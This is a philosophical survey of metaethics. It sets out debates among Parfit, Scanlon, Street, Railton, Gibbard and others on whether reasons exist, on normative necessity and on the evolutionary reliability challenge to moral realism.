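Schroeder calls his naturalism "conservative" because he is more confident that some things matter than that reasons reduce to anything, and he would give up the reduction if he had to choose. He contrasts it with "flamboyant" naturalism, whose defenders would sacrifice ordinary convictions to save their theory. Conservative naturalism includes the claim that some things matter, so if it is true, they do. He compares naturalists like himself to geologists who disagree about how a mountain formed but do not doubt that it is there.

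This is a good answer to Parfit's fears, but not to his arguments. Parfit thought that if reasons reduce to natural facts, nothing matters, so he believed the two parts of Schroeder's view cannot both be true. Schroeder shows only that Parfit had no reason to hope the combined view is false. Parfit became less hostile to his rivals in his third volume, where he announced agreement with Railton and the expressivist Allan Gibbard.

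Sharon Street, a constructivist, gave a more radical reply in "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters" (2017). She agrees with Parfit that nothing matters if things can matter only independently of everyone's attitudes. But she thinks this is no reason for despair, because things matter from the point of view of creatures who value them. A mother who learns that her child's life does not matter independently of what anyone values has learned nothing that should make her care less.

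The drawback of this view is clearest in Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the normal way except that he is indifferent to agony on any future Tuesday. He would choose excruciating pain next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. In an earlier paper defending such indifference, Street had accepted that if the man's attitudes really fit together, he would have no reason to choose differently. She added that he would be so unlike any human being that our sense that he must be mistaken is a poor guide. Parfit thought the man would have a decisive reason to prefer the discomfort on Wednesday, because of what the agony on Tuesday would be like.

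## Parfit and Scanlon on truths that need nothing to exist, 2011–2017

Parfit thought that a man who is indifferent to his own agony on future Tuesdays is making a mistake, whatever he cares about. If so, the man has missed a truth about reasons. A robust realist would add that he has missed a part of reality. Parfit and Scanlon both denied that the truth depends on any such part of reality, but they defended this denial in different ways.

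### Parfit on two ways of existing

Parfit accepted alethic realism for claims about rocks, stars and other concrete things, but rejected it for arithmetic and logic. The view is very plausible for ordinary claims. "There is milk in the fridge" is true because of the milk, and it stops being true when someone drinks the milk. But if a bowl contains two apples and someone adds two more, it has to contain four. Parfit concluded that if there is any dependence here, reality depends on the truths. "It would be reality that must correspond to these truths", he wrote in a passage that Akhlaghi quotes, and not even an omnipotent God could have made it false that two and two are four.

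This is a good reason to deny that arithmetic depends on apples. But platonists deny that too, because they think arithmetic describes numbers, which have no location. Parfit still had to explain how "there are prime numbers greater than 100" can be true if reality contains no numbers.

Parfit distinguished several senses of "exist" and "there are". In a wide sense, things exist whenever we can make true claims about them. Stars also exist in a narrower sense, as concrete parts of the world in space and time. Numbers and reasons exist only in what Parfit called a "non-ontological sense". He treated possibility similarly. If an engineer designed a bridge with three arches that nobody built, we can truly say that there is a possible bridge that would have had three arches, though no such bridge actually exists. Skorupski was stricter and denied that there are any merely possible children for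 us to talk about.

Mintz-Woo reconstructs one of Parfit's arguments in *On Parfit's Ontology*:

1. There are abstract things, such as numbers and reasons.
2. Whatever there is exists in some narrow sense.
3. Abstract things do not exist as concrete parts of space and time.
4. So abstract things exist in the non-ontological sense.

The conclusion follows only if there are no other narrow senses. Platonists think there is another, because they think numbers are part of reality but outside space and time. The argument does not rule this out.

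Parfit answered that it is not clear what platonists are asserting. He compared the question whether numbers exist in an ontological sense with the claim that some headaches are correct and others mistaken. When the metaphysician Cian Dorr denied that numbers belong to "the ultimate furniture of reality", Parfit complained that Dorr had not explained what he was denying. Mintz-Woo thinks Dorr's meaning is clear enough, since Dorr believes that the world of material objects is the whole of reality and platonists deny this.

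Parfit had a point, since it is hard to say what a platonist adds to "there is a number seven, and it is nowhere in space" by saying that seven is part of reality. But if it is unclear what it would mean for reasons to be part of reality, it is equally unclear what Parfit means by denying that they are, and so how his view differs from robust realism. If the meaning is clear, he needs an argument that reasons are not part of reality.

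Parfit imagined that nothing had ever existed in the ontological sense, so that there were no stars, atoms, space, time or God. It would then have been true that nothing existed. He inferred that at least this truth would have existed, in a different sense, along with many others, such as the truth that there are prime numbers greater than 100. We can add truths about reasons to his list. Even if there had never been anyone to suffer, it would still have been true that if someone were in agony, that would be a reason for them to want it to stop.

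Mintz-Woo replies on the platonist's behalf that we have not imagined a world without numbers. We have pictured the stars and the space around them disappearing, but we cannot tell from this whether numbers are gone too, because they were never in space. Platonists usually think that numbers exist in every possible world, and if they are right, a completely empty world is impossible.

So the argument does not refute platonism, but it is a bigger problem for robust realists about reasons, who think that the relation of counting in favour is as much a part of the world as agony is. In a world without creatures, nothing counts in favour of anything, yet the pure principle about agony seems just as true. A robust realist could say that the relation exists even where it connects nothing, as some philosophers think redness would exist even if nothing were red, but this would make the relation rather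 less like agony.

### Properties and the comparison with arithmetic

Parfit also took the pleonastic sense of "property" to show that normative properties carry no ontological commitment. In his review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, van Roojen objects that although "this has the property of being a black hole" adds nothing to "this is a black hole", neither claim is ontologically lightweight. The paraphrase shows only that using the word "property" adds no *further* commitment, not how much we were committed to already. Akhlaghi similarly objects that even if "exist" has a non-ontological sense, Parfit needs grounds for thinking that reasons exist only in that sense.

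Parfit's position therefore depends mainly on the comparison with arithmetic and logic. The philosopher Julia Driver objected that he had got rid of supernatural agents only to rely on "another hidden, occult realm". She did not think mathematics could help him, because tautologies are necessarily true but empty. Parfit replied that mathematics does not consist of empty tautologies and that its truths do not imply a hidden realm. Driver also complained that he did not explain why his basic normative claims are true. He answered that we should not expect an explanation for the most fundamental truths of any such kind. For example, we may be unable to explain why no statement could be both wholly true and wholly false, but this gives us no serious reason to doubt it.

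The comparison with arithmetic shows that a truth can be respectable without being about anything in space and time. It leaves open whether such truths require anything to exist, because philosophers disagree about that in the case of arithmetic too. Platonists think arithmetic requires numbers to exist. In 1980 Hartry Field argued that arithmetic, taken literally, is false because there are no numbers, and that scientists could in principle do without it. Most people find this hard to take seriously, because they are much surer of arithmetic than of any theory about what exists. Parfit was just as sure that we have reason to avoid agony. But many philosophers are less confident of claims about reasons than of arithmetic, and may well prefer to give those claims up.

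### Scanlon's domains

Scanlon (2014), in *Being Realistic About Reasons*, also treats mathematics and reasons together, but he does not use a special sense of "exist". He calls his position Reasons Fundamentalism: there are truths about reasons, and we cannot restate them without using the concept of a reason. The basic concept is a relation with four terms,

R(p, x, c, a),

which holds when the fact p is a reason for the person x, in circumstances c, to do a or to have the attitude a. Nagel discusses one of Scanlon's examples in The New York Review of Books. Someone is driving a fast car towards a pedestrian. Here p is the fact that the car will injure and perhaps kill the pedestrian unless the driver turns the wheel, x is the driver, c is the situation on the road, and a is turning the wheel. A naturalist can accept that all of these exist. Only R, the relation of being a reason, raises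 Mackie's question.

Scanlon takes the metaphysical objection to be that irreducible normative truths conflict with plausible views about "what there is". According to a review of Scanlon's *Being Realistic About Reasons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, critics such as Mackie simply assume that there are only physical objects and other things that scientists can study. Scanlon rejects this assumption. His own view "does not privilege science but takes as basic a range of domains". A domain is a subject with its own concepts and standards for settling questions. His examples include mathematics, science, and moral and practical reasoning.

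Scanlon thinks we settle questions about what exists in a domain, such as mathematics or physics, by the same kind of reasoning we use for other questions in that domain. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, and Scanlon thinks that once we have followed the proof, there is no further question whether the primes it concerns really exist. Physicists use scientific reasoning to settle whether there are bosons, a kind of subatomic particle. We settle whether a driver has a reason to turn the wheel by considering whether the car would otherwise hit a pedestrian and whether that counts in favour of turning. Scanlon thinks someone is confused if they then ask what feature of the world makes it count in favour, but will not accept an answer that mentions reasons.

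Scanlon adds that claims in one domain must not conflict with claims in another, so people cannot believe whatever they like just by assigning it to a domain of its own. A farmer who says that a witch's curse killed a cow contradicts what we know about how cows die, but a farmer who says that a cow's pain is a reason to call the vet contradicts nothing in veterinary science. Scientists have not found that all truths are about the natural world.

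A domain can also turn out to contain fewer truths than people hoped. Nagel mentions the efforts of William James and Sidgwick to put communication with the dead on a scientific basis. If careful people keep failing to reach stable conclusions about a subject, they may have to accept that it contains no truths. Scanlon allows for something like this on a small scale. According to *Scanlon on ontology of reason relations* (2017), he calls his view "realistic" partly because he accepts that some normative claims are neither determinately true nor determinately false. These safeguards would not exclude a rival set of "reasons" that was equally orderly and conflicted with nothing in science, and critics have pressed Scanlon hard on that case.

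Scanlon's view resembles Carnap's, since neither thinks we can sensibly ask whether numbers exist without relying on the standards of arithmetic. But Carnap thought we choose these standards when we adopt a language, whereas Scanlon thinks truths about reasons are independent of us and that most of them do not follow from the meanings of words. His view therefore avoids making these truths depend on our choice of language, but he cannot use Carnap's explanation of how a domain's standards settle what is true.

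### Pure principles, natural facts and supervenience

Scanlon uses the distinction between pure and mixed normative claims to explain supervenience. Suppose that Anna is driving towards a cyclist:

1. If turning the wheel would keep a driver from hitting someone, that is a reason for the driver to turn it.
2. Turning the wheel would keep Anna from hitting the cyclist.
3. So Anna has a reason to turn the wheel.

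The claim about all drivers is pure, and the conclusion about Anna's reason is mixed. Suppose Ben is in a situation exactly like Anna's in every natural respect. Turning the wheel would also keep him from hitting someone, and the principle applies to all drivers, so he must have the same reason. If he has no such reason, there must be some natural difference between their situations, perhaps that the figure on the road ahead of him is made of cardboard.

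Anna may have a reason to turn the wheel even when she ought not to. If turning it would send her car into a bus queue, she still has that reason, but she has stronger reasons not to turn it. To explain why drivers in exactly similar situations *ought* to do the same thing, we also need pure principles about how reasons compare.

All the mixed truths about a possible world follow from its natural facts together with the pure principles. If the pure principles are the same in every world, then two worlds with the same natural facts must have the same mixed truths. Scanlon can therefore answer Mackie's puzzle about how an act can be wrong "because" it causes pain. Under a pure principle, the fact that an act causes pain is a reason against it, so the pain does not have to produce wrongness by some strange mechanism. Mackie would no doubt ask why the principle holds. Scanlon thinks that we can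 sometimes derive a principle from a more general one, but that we can never explain it in non-normative terms.

The explanation assumes that the pure principles are the same in every possible world, which Kit Fine questioned in 2002. He distinguished several kinds of necessity. *Metaphysically* necessary truths follow from the natures of things, as the truth that water contains hydrogen follows from what water is. The laws of nature seem to be necessary in a weaker way. Nothing can travel faster than light, but this may not be part of what it is to be a thing or to travel, and if it isn't, the laws could have been different. Fine proposed that the basic moral principles have their own weaker kind of necessity, which he called normative necessity.

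This suggestion should appeal to someone who thinks that normative concepts are irreducible. If being a reason were just a matter of serving desires, it would follow from what a reason is that facts about desires give us reasons. Non-naturalists reject all such definitions, so it may not be part of the nature of agony, or of the relation of being a reason, that agony gives anyone a reason. In that case, it is hard to see why a world could not have had the same agony but different reasons.

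In 2017 Gideon Rosen applied this thought to Scanlon, who had suggested that pure principles are metaphysically necessary. Rosen argued that, given Scanlon's other commitments, he would do better to treat some of them as metaphysically contingent and necessary only in a weaker sense. In *Normative realism and ontology* (2017), Scanlon replied to Rosen and other critics by clarifying his account of supervenience and domains. Rosen later defended the contingency of some moral principles against further objections in *The Modal Status of Moral Principles* (2021), where he compared these principles with the laws of nature.

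If Fine and Rosen are right, Scanlon can still explain why two drivers in the same world cannot differ only in their reasons, but not why a driver in another possible world must have the same reasons as Anna, at least if "possible" means metaphysically possible. Jackson's argument for naturalism would also fail at its first step, because he compared acts in different possible worlds.

Many philosophers find contingent moral principles hard to accept. Parfit told Driver that he called some moral truths necessary because he could not see how torturing people for fun could fail to be wrong. Fine could agree with this in the normative sense of "could". But if cruelty is wrong here and permissible in another metaphysically possible world with the same natural facts as ours, then it seems a sort of luck that we live under the principle we do, which makes the principle's authority over us harder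 to understand.

If pure normative principles were contingent, two worlds could be naturally alike but differ in which of these principles are true. A robust realist could say that the worlds differ in their non-natural parts. Parfit would have to say that they differ in what is true without differing in what exists. The comparison with arithmetic would also fail, since nobody thinks that two and two might have been five. So Parfit had more need than a robust realist to hold that pure principles are metaphysically necessary.

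### Where Parfit and Scanlon differ

Both of them believed in irreducible truths about reasons and thought that robust realists worry about the wrong thing. Veluwenkamp presents them as defending one view, on which true judgements have ontological implications in science but not in every other domain. This fits Parfit better than it fits Scanlon. Their disagreement, and their distance from Skorupski and the robust realists, comes out in how each would answer the question whether reason relations exist:

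- Robust realists say yes, and think that these relations are a non-natural part of reality.
- Parfit said yes, but only in the non-ontological sense.
- Scanlon says yes, by the standards of normative reasoning, which are the only standards that apply.
- Skorupski says no, although he thinks that many claims about reasons are true.

Parfit needed a contrast between things that exist in the weighty sense, like stars, and things that do not. Scanlon rejects this contrast. On his account, physicists use the standards of physics to find out whether there are bosons, but that does not make bosons exist in a weightier way than numbers do. According to Mintz-Woo, Scanlon's position implies that questions about existence make no sense outside a domain, whereas Parfit thought that many concrete objects exist in an ontological sense.

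Parfit was more open than Scanlon to the suspicion of special pleading, because he exempted reasons from a demand that he applied to stars. Van Roojen adds that Parfit left it to his opponents to explain what "ontologically weighty" would mean. Scanlon treats all domains alike, but he has to convince people that there is no general question about what exists. Many philosophers think they understand that question. They can ask whether there are any abstract objects, for instance, without asking whether mathematicians have made a mistake.

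### The agreement with Railton and Gibbard

In 2011 Parfit considered naturalists and expressivists close to nihilists. By 2017 he thought that two of the best of them, Railton and Gibbard, nearly agreed with him. Both had written about his work in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017), a collection that Peter Singer edited as a companion to Parfit's third volume. Van Roojen reports that Parfit was deeply unsettled that brilliant philosophers found opposing views compelling, and that he wanted to show that the conflict was smaller than it looked.

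Parfit did this mainly by distinguishing, much as Copp had, between facts as states of affairs and facts as pieces of information, which Parfit called the contents of true thoughts. He wanted normative facts to differ from natural ones only in the informational sense, and normative properties to differ from natural ones only in the fine-grained sense of "property", in which there is a different property for each description.

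Railton had suggested that normative and natural concepts might be two ways of thinking about one property. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he imagines that some concepts work like a "job description" that specifies a complex role for something to fill. Parfit replied that he rejected naturalism but could accept almost everything Railton said in support of it. He thought Railton only needed to add that rightness, in the non-ontological sense, is a different property from the natural property that makes acts right. Railton said he had no objection to this use of the word "property", as long as nobody thinks of the extra properties as further things in the world.

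Gibbard's view starts further from Parfit's. He explains the thought that the doctor ought to treat the burned patient as, roughly, a plan to treat that patient if one is in the doctor's position. Parfit took him to allow that such a thought can be true, and that its content is then a normative fact distinct from every natural fact. Gibbard observed that they have little left to disagree about if what Parfit called a property in the fine-grained sense is what Gibbard calls the concept of a property. Parfit withdrew much of his earlier criticism. He came to think that Gibbard's account explains a good deal of normative thinking, but that Gibbard should call himself a cognitivist, since people who make normative judgements are trying to get things right.

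### Is anything irreducible except the concepts?

Parfit's concessions made agreement easier, but it is not clear how much of his own view they left intact. They bring back the difficulty from his exchange with Copp. If normative facts are only the contents of true thoughts, most non-analytical naturalists already believe in them. Van Roojen concludes that the difference between natural and normative properties may then be a difference between ways of thinking about the same property.

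The phrase "in the mind" is a little unfair to Parfit, because the content of a thought is what someone thinks, not the act of thinking it. It would be true that seven is prime, for example, even if nobody had ever thought it. Railton can agree with that, so it does not restore the disagreement.

The new distinctions also undermine Parfit's own Triviality Objection, which was that if minimising suffering were the same property as being what we ought to do, the doctor would have no positive normative fact to learn. In the informational sense of "fact", she could learn one even if the two are one property in the world. Parfit could reply that the fact must involve a further property. But Railton has already granted a further property in the fine-grained sense, and if Parfit means a further feature of the world, he is committed to robust realism.

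Parfit and the naturalist still disagree about whether there is a natural explanation of why the basic principles are true. A naturalist who identifies the two properties can say that the doctor ought to do what minimises suffering because being what she ought to do consists in minimising suffering. Parfit thought that the act's effect on suffering *makes* it what she ought to do, and that no identity between properties explains this. The disagreement is real, but far smaller than the one that Parfit had thought would decide whether his life's work was worthwhile.

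The retreat to information gives Parfit a good answer to Mackie's complaint that objective values would be very strange entities, because the contents of true normative thoughts are no stranger than the contents of thoughts about anything else. It helps much less with objectivity. The man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays thinks he has no reason to avoid it, while Parfit thought the man has a decisive reason to. Both thoughts have a content, and if normative facts are the contents of *true* thoughts, we have to know which thought is true before we can say which content is a fact. We cannot then explain why Parfit's thought is the true one by saying that it fits the facts.

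If two people disagree about whether there is milk in the fridge, one of them is right because of what is in the fridge. A robust realist can say something similar about the agony and its relation to the wish to avoid it, and a naturalist can appeal to whichever natural property the concept of a reason picks out. Parfit rejected both answers, as well as the constructivist's answer that the man is wrong only if his attitudes do not fit together.

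Parfit might have said that a man who does not care about future agony on Tuesdays is wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants, and that nothing further explains why, just as nothing explains why two and two are four. That position is consistent and does not make reasons depend on minds. But the claim that the man would be wrong whatever anyone thought is itself a normative claim, about what people would have reason to want in various circumstances. Gibbard can make the same claim and explain it as part of a plan to avoid agony on Tuesdays even in a situation where one does not care about it. Parfit thought that such claims are true in a stronger sense than this explanation provides. In the third volume he described that sense by saying that someone who makes a true normative judgement is "getting it right", but he did not explain what getting it right involves when there is no part of reality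 to be right about.

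## Would true normative beliefs be a coincidence? The dispute since 2006

Suppose Parfit was right that a man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays is making a mistake. Parfit's belief presumably came from his genes, his upbringing and years of reflection. But the truth about what the man has reason to want did not influence any of these, because on Parfit's view such truths have no effects. It can therefore seem lucky that Parfit's belief is true. The reliability challenge is the demand to explain why our normative beliefs match truths of this kind. According to *Ethics and Mathematics*, philosophers increasingly regard it as the most serious challenge to moral realism.

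### From causes to explanations

The challenge comes from Benacerraf's 1973 puzzle about how we could know anything about numbers. Benacerraf relied on a causal theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if they stand in some causal relation to the things it is about.

As Clarke-Doane (2016) explains in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, few philosophers still accept this version of the problem. The causal theory has trouble even with ordinary knowledge of general truths. For example, we know that everyone dies, although most people have had no effect on us. Alvin Goldman, who proposed the theory, meant it to cover only empirical knowledge and later gave it up.

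In 1989 Hartry Field restated the problem without relying on any theory of knowledge. Mathematicians' beliefs are highly correlated with the mathematical facts, in that most of the mathematical sentences they accept are true. Field was willing to assume that these beliefs are true and that people have some good reasons to hold them. He asked only for an explanation of the correlation. He thought that if the correlation seems impossible in principle to explain, that tends to undermine the beliefs, whatever reasons we had for them.

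This demand is fairly modest. People were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone could explain how vision works, so the present lack of an explanation is not enough to undermine our normative beliefs. The explanation also need not convince a sceptic. Biologists rely on what they see when they explain why eyesight is reliable, and Field had no objection to that.

For reasons, the challenge goes like this:

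1. Many of our beliefs about reasons match the pure normative truths.
2. When beliefs and truths match this well, either the truths influence the beliefs, or the beliefs determine the truths, or something else accounts for both, or the match is a coincidence.
3. According to non-realist cognitivists, normative truths do not influence our beliefs, and our beliefs do not determine normative truths.
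4. So unless something else accounts for both, the match is a coincidence.
5. If the match would be a coincidence, we should either stop trusting our beliefs about reasons or stop thinking that their truth is independent of us.

### The Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) gave an evolutionary version of the challenge. Her premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay good treatment in kind. Creatures who thought kinship was a reason to harm someone would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to have similar tendencies, such as some inclination to help those who have groomed them.

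Street thinks our ancestors inherited unreflective tendencies to experience certain responses as called for, rather than judgements about reasons, and only later became able to put these tendencies into words and question them. People can decide on reflection to resist such a tendency, but if the tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been different too. If we had evolved to be more like lions, for instance, men might feel that killing another man's offspring was called for, and women might not hold it against them. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and presents her argument as conditional on their being roughly right.

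Anyone who believes in evaluative truths that are independent of all our evaluative attitudes has to say whether these truths were related to the way natural selection shaped those attitudes.

Suppose the normative truths had nothing to do with how natural selection shaped our evaluative judgements. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would reach Bermuda only by luck, and in the same way most of our evaluative judgements would probably be false. One might reply that we can reflect on our values and correct them. Street answers that we assess some evaluative judgements by relying on others, so if selection has distorted all of them, the judgements we rely on to correct the others are distorted too.

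If there is a relation, the obvious suggestion is that our ancestors did better because they could recognise truths about reasons. Parfit suggested something like this when he compared our ability to respond to reasons with the speed of cheetahs and the long necks of giraffes. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others. She prefers the adaptive link account, which says that the belief that we should help those who have helped us was useful because it led people to return favours, whether or not it was true. The belief linked a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex makes us pull a hand away from a hot surface. Street argues that this account is simpler and clearer than the tracking account, and better explains why people make the judgements they do.

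The tracking account still has defenders. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it fail. This could help a naturalist, who can say that being a reason is a natural property and that noticing this property helped people survive. It helps Parfit less, because if truths about reasons have no effects, it is hard to see how their truth could have made believing them more useful. So a non-realist cognitivist needs a relation between selection and normative truth that doesn't require the truths to cause anything.

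### What the odds assume

An invented example shows why a match might seem unlikely. Suppose we answer 20 yes-or-no questions about reasons, and each answer is independent of the others and equally likely to be "yes" or "no" whatever the truth is. Of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sets of answers, one is entirely right, 20 contain one mistake and 190 contain two. The chance of getting 18 or more right is therefore 211 in 1,048,576, or about 0.0002.

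This calculation treats our answers as independent, but a species that values survival will probably also value food, shelter and safety. It also treats selection as a series of coin tosses, although selection made it almost certain that we would think survival is good. So our chance of being right about that is close to one if survival is good, and close to zero if it isn't.

To get back to a probability of one half, we would have to say that survival was as likely to be bad as good. But it is hard to see what this could mean if pure normative truths are necessary, as Parfit thought. There would then never have been a chance, of the kind a coin has of landing heads, that agony would give us no reason to avoid it.

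Perhaps one half is instead how confident we should be if we set aside all our normative beliefs, much as we test a thermometer without relying on its own readings. But we would then also set aside our beliefs about how confident we should be in anything. The principle that we should divide our confidence equally between the possible answers is itself a normative claim, and philosophers dispute it.

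So we can't use figures like these to show that our normative beliefs are probably false. We may still want an explanation of the match between those beliefs and the normative truths. If two strangers had written identical diaries, we would want to know why, even if we couldn't calculate the odds.

### Lions and calculators

Parfit discussed a version of the argument about reasons for belief, which Marrone (2019) quotes at length in *Sul cognitivismo non metafisico di Parfit*. If three lions had entered an early human's cave and only two had left, it may have helped him to realise that one was still inside. Beliefs about what we have reason to believe were useful because they led people to true beliefs of this kind, so natural selection disposed us to have them. But these normative beliefs would have had the same effects whether or not they were true. We also have no empirical evidence for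 them, so if we have no other way of knowing whether they are true, we can't justifiably believe them.

Parfit replied that we do have another way, because some normative beliefs are credible in themselves and we can respond to this credibility even though it has no effect on us. He compared this with mathematics and logic. A calculator's circuits cause the right answer to appear on the screen, though numbers have no effect on the circuits. Likewise, people who reason validly respond to the validity of an inference, even though validity doesn't cause anything.

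Marrone finds this mysterious. He thinks that any property we react to must cause our reaction. He also thinks that if mathematical truths have no causal connection with our beliefs about them, they must all be analytic, or true by virtue of meaning, and that the same goes for normative truths. Parfit could offer the calculator as a counterexample to the first claim, since it gives correct answers that numbers did not cause. The second claim needs more argument, because it is not obvious why a truth that has no effects must be analytic.

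But we can explain why calculators are reliable. Engineers who knew arithmetic designed them, and a customer would return one that added 7 and 5 and got 11. If nobody designed us to be right about reasons, we need some other explanation of our reliability.

Natural selection can explain why our beliefs about simple arithmetic tend to be true. Someone who thought that three minus two is zero might have seen three lions enter a cave and two leave, and then walked in. This mistake is dangerous because there really is a lion in the cave. Mistakes about practical reasons need not be dangerous in this way. Suppose that, contrary to what most people think, we have no more reason to care for our own children than for anyone else's. Parents who favour their own children would then be mistaken, but they would probably leave more descendants than parents who recognised the truth.

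Reasons for belief are an intermediate case. Selection can explain why we form beliefs in ways that usually lead to the truth about lions. To conclude that we are also right about what gives us *reasons* for belief, we have to add that we have reason to form beliefs in these ways. This is very plausible, but it is a normative claim that selection does not establish.

It is also unclear what Parfit meant by "respond". Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, takes him to mean that the way our minds are constituted disposes us to believe the right things. If that is all he meant, saying that we respond to reasons just restates the claim that our beliefs match the truth.

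Parfit also conceded that if evolution had produced most of our normative beliefs, this would count strongly against the view that we respond to their credibility. He argued at some length that evolution had not produced them. Chappell finds this puzzling, because if evolution did not produce these beliefs, other natural causes did, and normative truths have no more influence on those causes than on evolution.

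In his third volume, Parfit replied that we do not know enough about the other causes of our beliefs to assume that they are all unrelated to the truth of those beliefs. Some causes clearly are unrelated. Parfit thought we could no longer justifiably assume that incest between siblings is wrong if we discovered that we believe this only because a hypnotist tossed a coin to decide what to make us believe.

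The example is convincing, but the reply depends on what "related" means. If a cause is related to the truth of a belief only when that truth helps cause the belief, no cause of our normative beliefs is related to their truth on Parfit's view. If a cause only has to lead reliably to true beliefs, evolution might count too, and Parfit need not have worried about it in particular. He complained that evolution would have given us the same beliefs whether or not they were true, but if normative truths have no effects, the same goes for a good education.

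### Third-factor explanations

Two things can match without influencing each other if something else accounts for both. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the challenge is strongest as a demand to explain the correlation between normative beliefs and normative truths, and he tries to meet it with an explanation of this kind. He calls it a pre-established harmony, after Leibniz's theory that God made minds and bodies run in step without affecting each other, like two clocks set by the same clockmaker. Others call it a third-factor explanation. It goes roughly like this:

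1. Survival is at least somewhat good, so we generally have some reason to do what helps us survive.
2. Selection favoured creatures that did what helped them survive.
3. Creatures that think they have reason to do something are more likely to do it.
4. So selection favoured creatures that thought they had reason to do what helped them survive.
5. Given the first premise, these thoughts were generally true.

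The third factor here is the fact that doing something helps us survive. This fact gives us a reason to do it and also explains why natural selection led us to believe that we have that reason. Unlike the tracking account, this explanation does not require the normative truth to cause the belief.

It would also greatly reduce the luck in the invented example. Suppose that the answers to all 20 questions depend on whether survival is good, and that selection gave us the answers that would be right if survival is good. We would then be right about all of them or none. If we thought it equally likely that survival is good or not, the chance of a good match would rise from about one in 5,000 to one in two.

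The usual objection is that this explanation is circular. The belief that survival is good is itself a product of selection, so we cannot rely on it if our evolved beliefs are in doubt. But Field allowed us to assume that our beliefs are true and asked only how they come to match the facts. Our explanation of why eyesight is reliable likewise assumes the truth of beliefs that we formed by using our eyes.

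A more serious problem is that creatures with very different values could give the same sort of explanation. A philosopher among the lion-like people could assume that it is good to spread one's own line, note that selection favoured men who killed other men's offspring, and conclude that her people's beliefs about such killing are generally true. If her explanation is as good as ours, then being able to give one is little evidence that we are right. Scientists who study eyesight can discover that it is unreliable, as they have, for example, with judgements of colour in dim light. Someone who gives a third-factor explanation can also discover mistakes, but only in beliefs that do not fit the normative premise they started from.

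This explanation also covers only some of our normative beliefs. The claim that survival is good does not explain why we would be right to think that we should keep promises when we lose something by keeping them, or that we have reason to prevent the suffering of animals.

Pain may be a better example. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers two cases for a normative claim, which we can take to be that pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad. If the claim is true, selection led us towards the truth by making us want to avoid pain and think it bad. If it is false, a great many of our normative beliefs are false and the sceptical conclusion is correct. Skarsaune concludes that either way the Darwinian dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about knowledge. This is a good answer for someone who is already confident that pain is bad, but it doesn't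 help anyone decide which of the two cases is actual.

### Better starting points

Chappell thinks realists should not concede so much. On his view, the causal origins of a normative belief never undermine it by themselves. He quotes Parfit's example of a despot who orders us to show that a clock is right without making any assumptions about the time. We couldn't do it, but that would not show that the clock is wrong. In the same way, nobody could show that our normative beliefs are reliable without making normative assumptions.

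Chappell distinguishes two ways of explaining why we are reliable about a subject. A *substantive* explanation, such as the one from survival, assumes some particular truths about the subject and shows that we would come to believe them. A *constitutive* explanation shows why we would be reliable given the general nature of the subject. For instance, physical objects have causal powers, so it is not surprising that we can detect them. Constructivists can explain our reliability about reasons in this way, because they think a person's reasons depend on her own commitments. Chappell takes Street to accept only constitutive explanations, and he sees no good reason for this restriction.

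Street compares the realist to someone who insists, without any independent evidence, that they have won the New York Lottery. The losers in the "normative lottery" would include people with coherent but very strange values, such as someone who cares above all about counting blades of grass. Chappell answers that we give each lottery ticket the same odds because we know the winner is drawn by chance, and the normative truths were not. He thinks pain is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad than good, and he finds nothing in Street's argument that should change his mind.

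According to Chappell, some psychologies are more "fitting" than others because they fit the normative truths. A fitting psychology might include accepting valid inferences, expecting the future to resemble the past, and starting from the belief that pain is bad. People with such a psychology are justified in their conclusions. Someone who thinks that pain is good may be equally coherent, but they are wrong. Chappell is not troubled that the two views have the same structure, since a true view could easily share its structure with false ones.

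This is a good answer to the demand for a neutral proof, but it doesn't let us tell from the inside whether our own psychology is fitting. Someone who thinks pain is good could accept everything Chappell says about fitting psychologies and conclude that his own is fitting.

Should this make us less confident? If two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, each should be less sure of their own, at least until they check. But both know that people sometimes make slips in arithmetic, and they agree on how to find them. The person who thinks pain is good may have made no slip in reasoning. He disagrees with us about where to start, and we may share no method for checking.

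Chappell adds that a critic might say we *ought* to be less confident, even if staying confident is coherent. He replies that this would be an objective truth about what we ought to believe, so the critic would be relying on realism to argue against it. But he overlooks that the critic can assume for the sake of argument that there are objective normative truths, and then argue that we would know very few of them.

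### Could we easily have been wrong?

Clarke-Doane argues that there is no satisfying account of what it would take to explain our reliability. He thinks the most reasonable demand is to show that our beliefs are *safe*, meaning that we could not easily have had false beliefs using the same method.

A belief can fail to be safe in two ways. The truth could easily have been different while the belief stayed the same, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock and would have been wrong a few minutes later. Or the person could easily have believed something else while the truth stayed the same, as when a hypnotist tosses a coin to decide which belief to implant. A necessary truth could not have been different, so our belief in one is safe if we also could not easily have believed anything else.

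The premise about natural selection may therefore help the realist. The more strongly selection favoured creatures that valued survival, the less easily we could have failed to value it. So if survival is good, our belief that it is good is safe. Street is probably right that we would have had different values if we had evolved like lions, but on this account that matters only if we could *easily* have evolved like lions. Beliefs that selection influenced less may be less safe. Many past societies accepted slavery, for example, and if history had gone a little differently, we might have too.

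This argument does not require normative truths to be necessary in the strongest sense. If some of them are more like laws of nature, as Rosen thinks, they still could not *easily* have been different.

Clarke-Doane combines this with a principle he calls Modal Security. Roughly, information that undermines our beliefs without showing that they are false must give us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it had it been false. On the usual view, beliefs in necessary truths are automatically sensitive, because those truths could not have been false. So if Modal Security is true, and we grant that our normative beliefs are necessarily true and that we could not easily have had different ones, the reliability challenge gives us no reason to doubt them.

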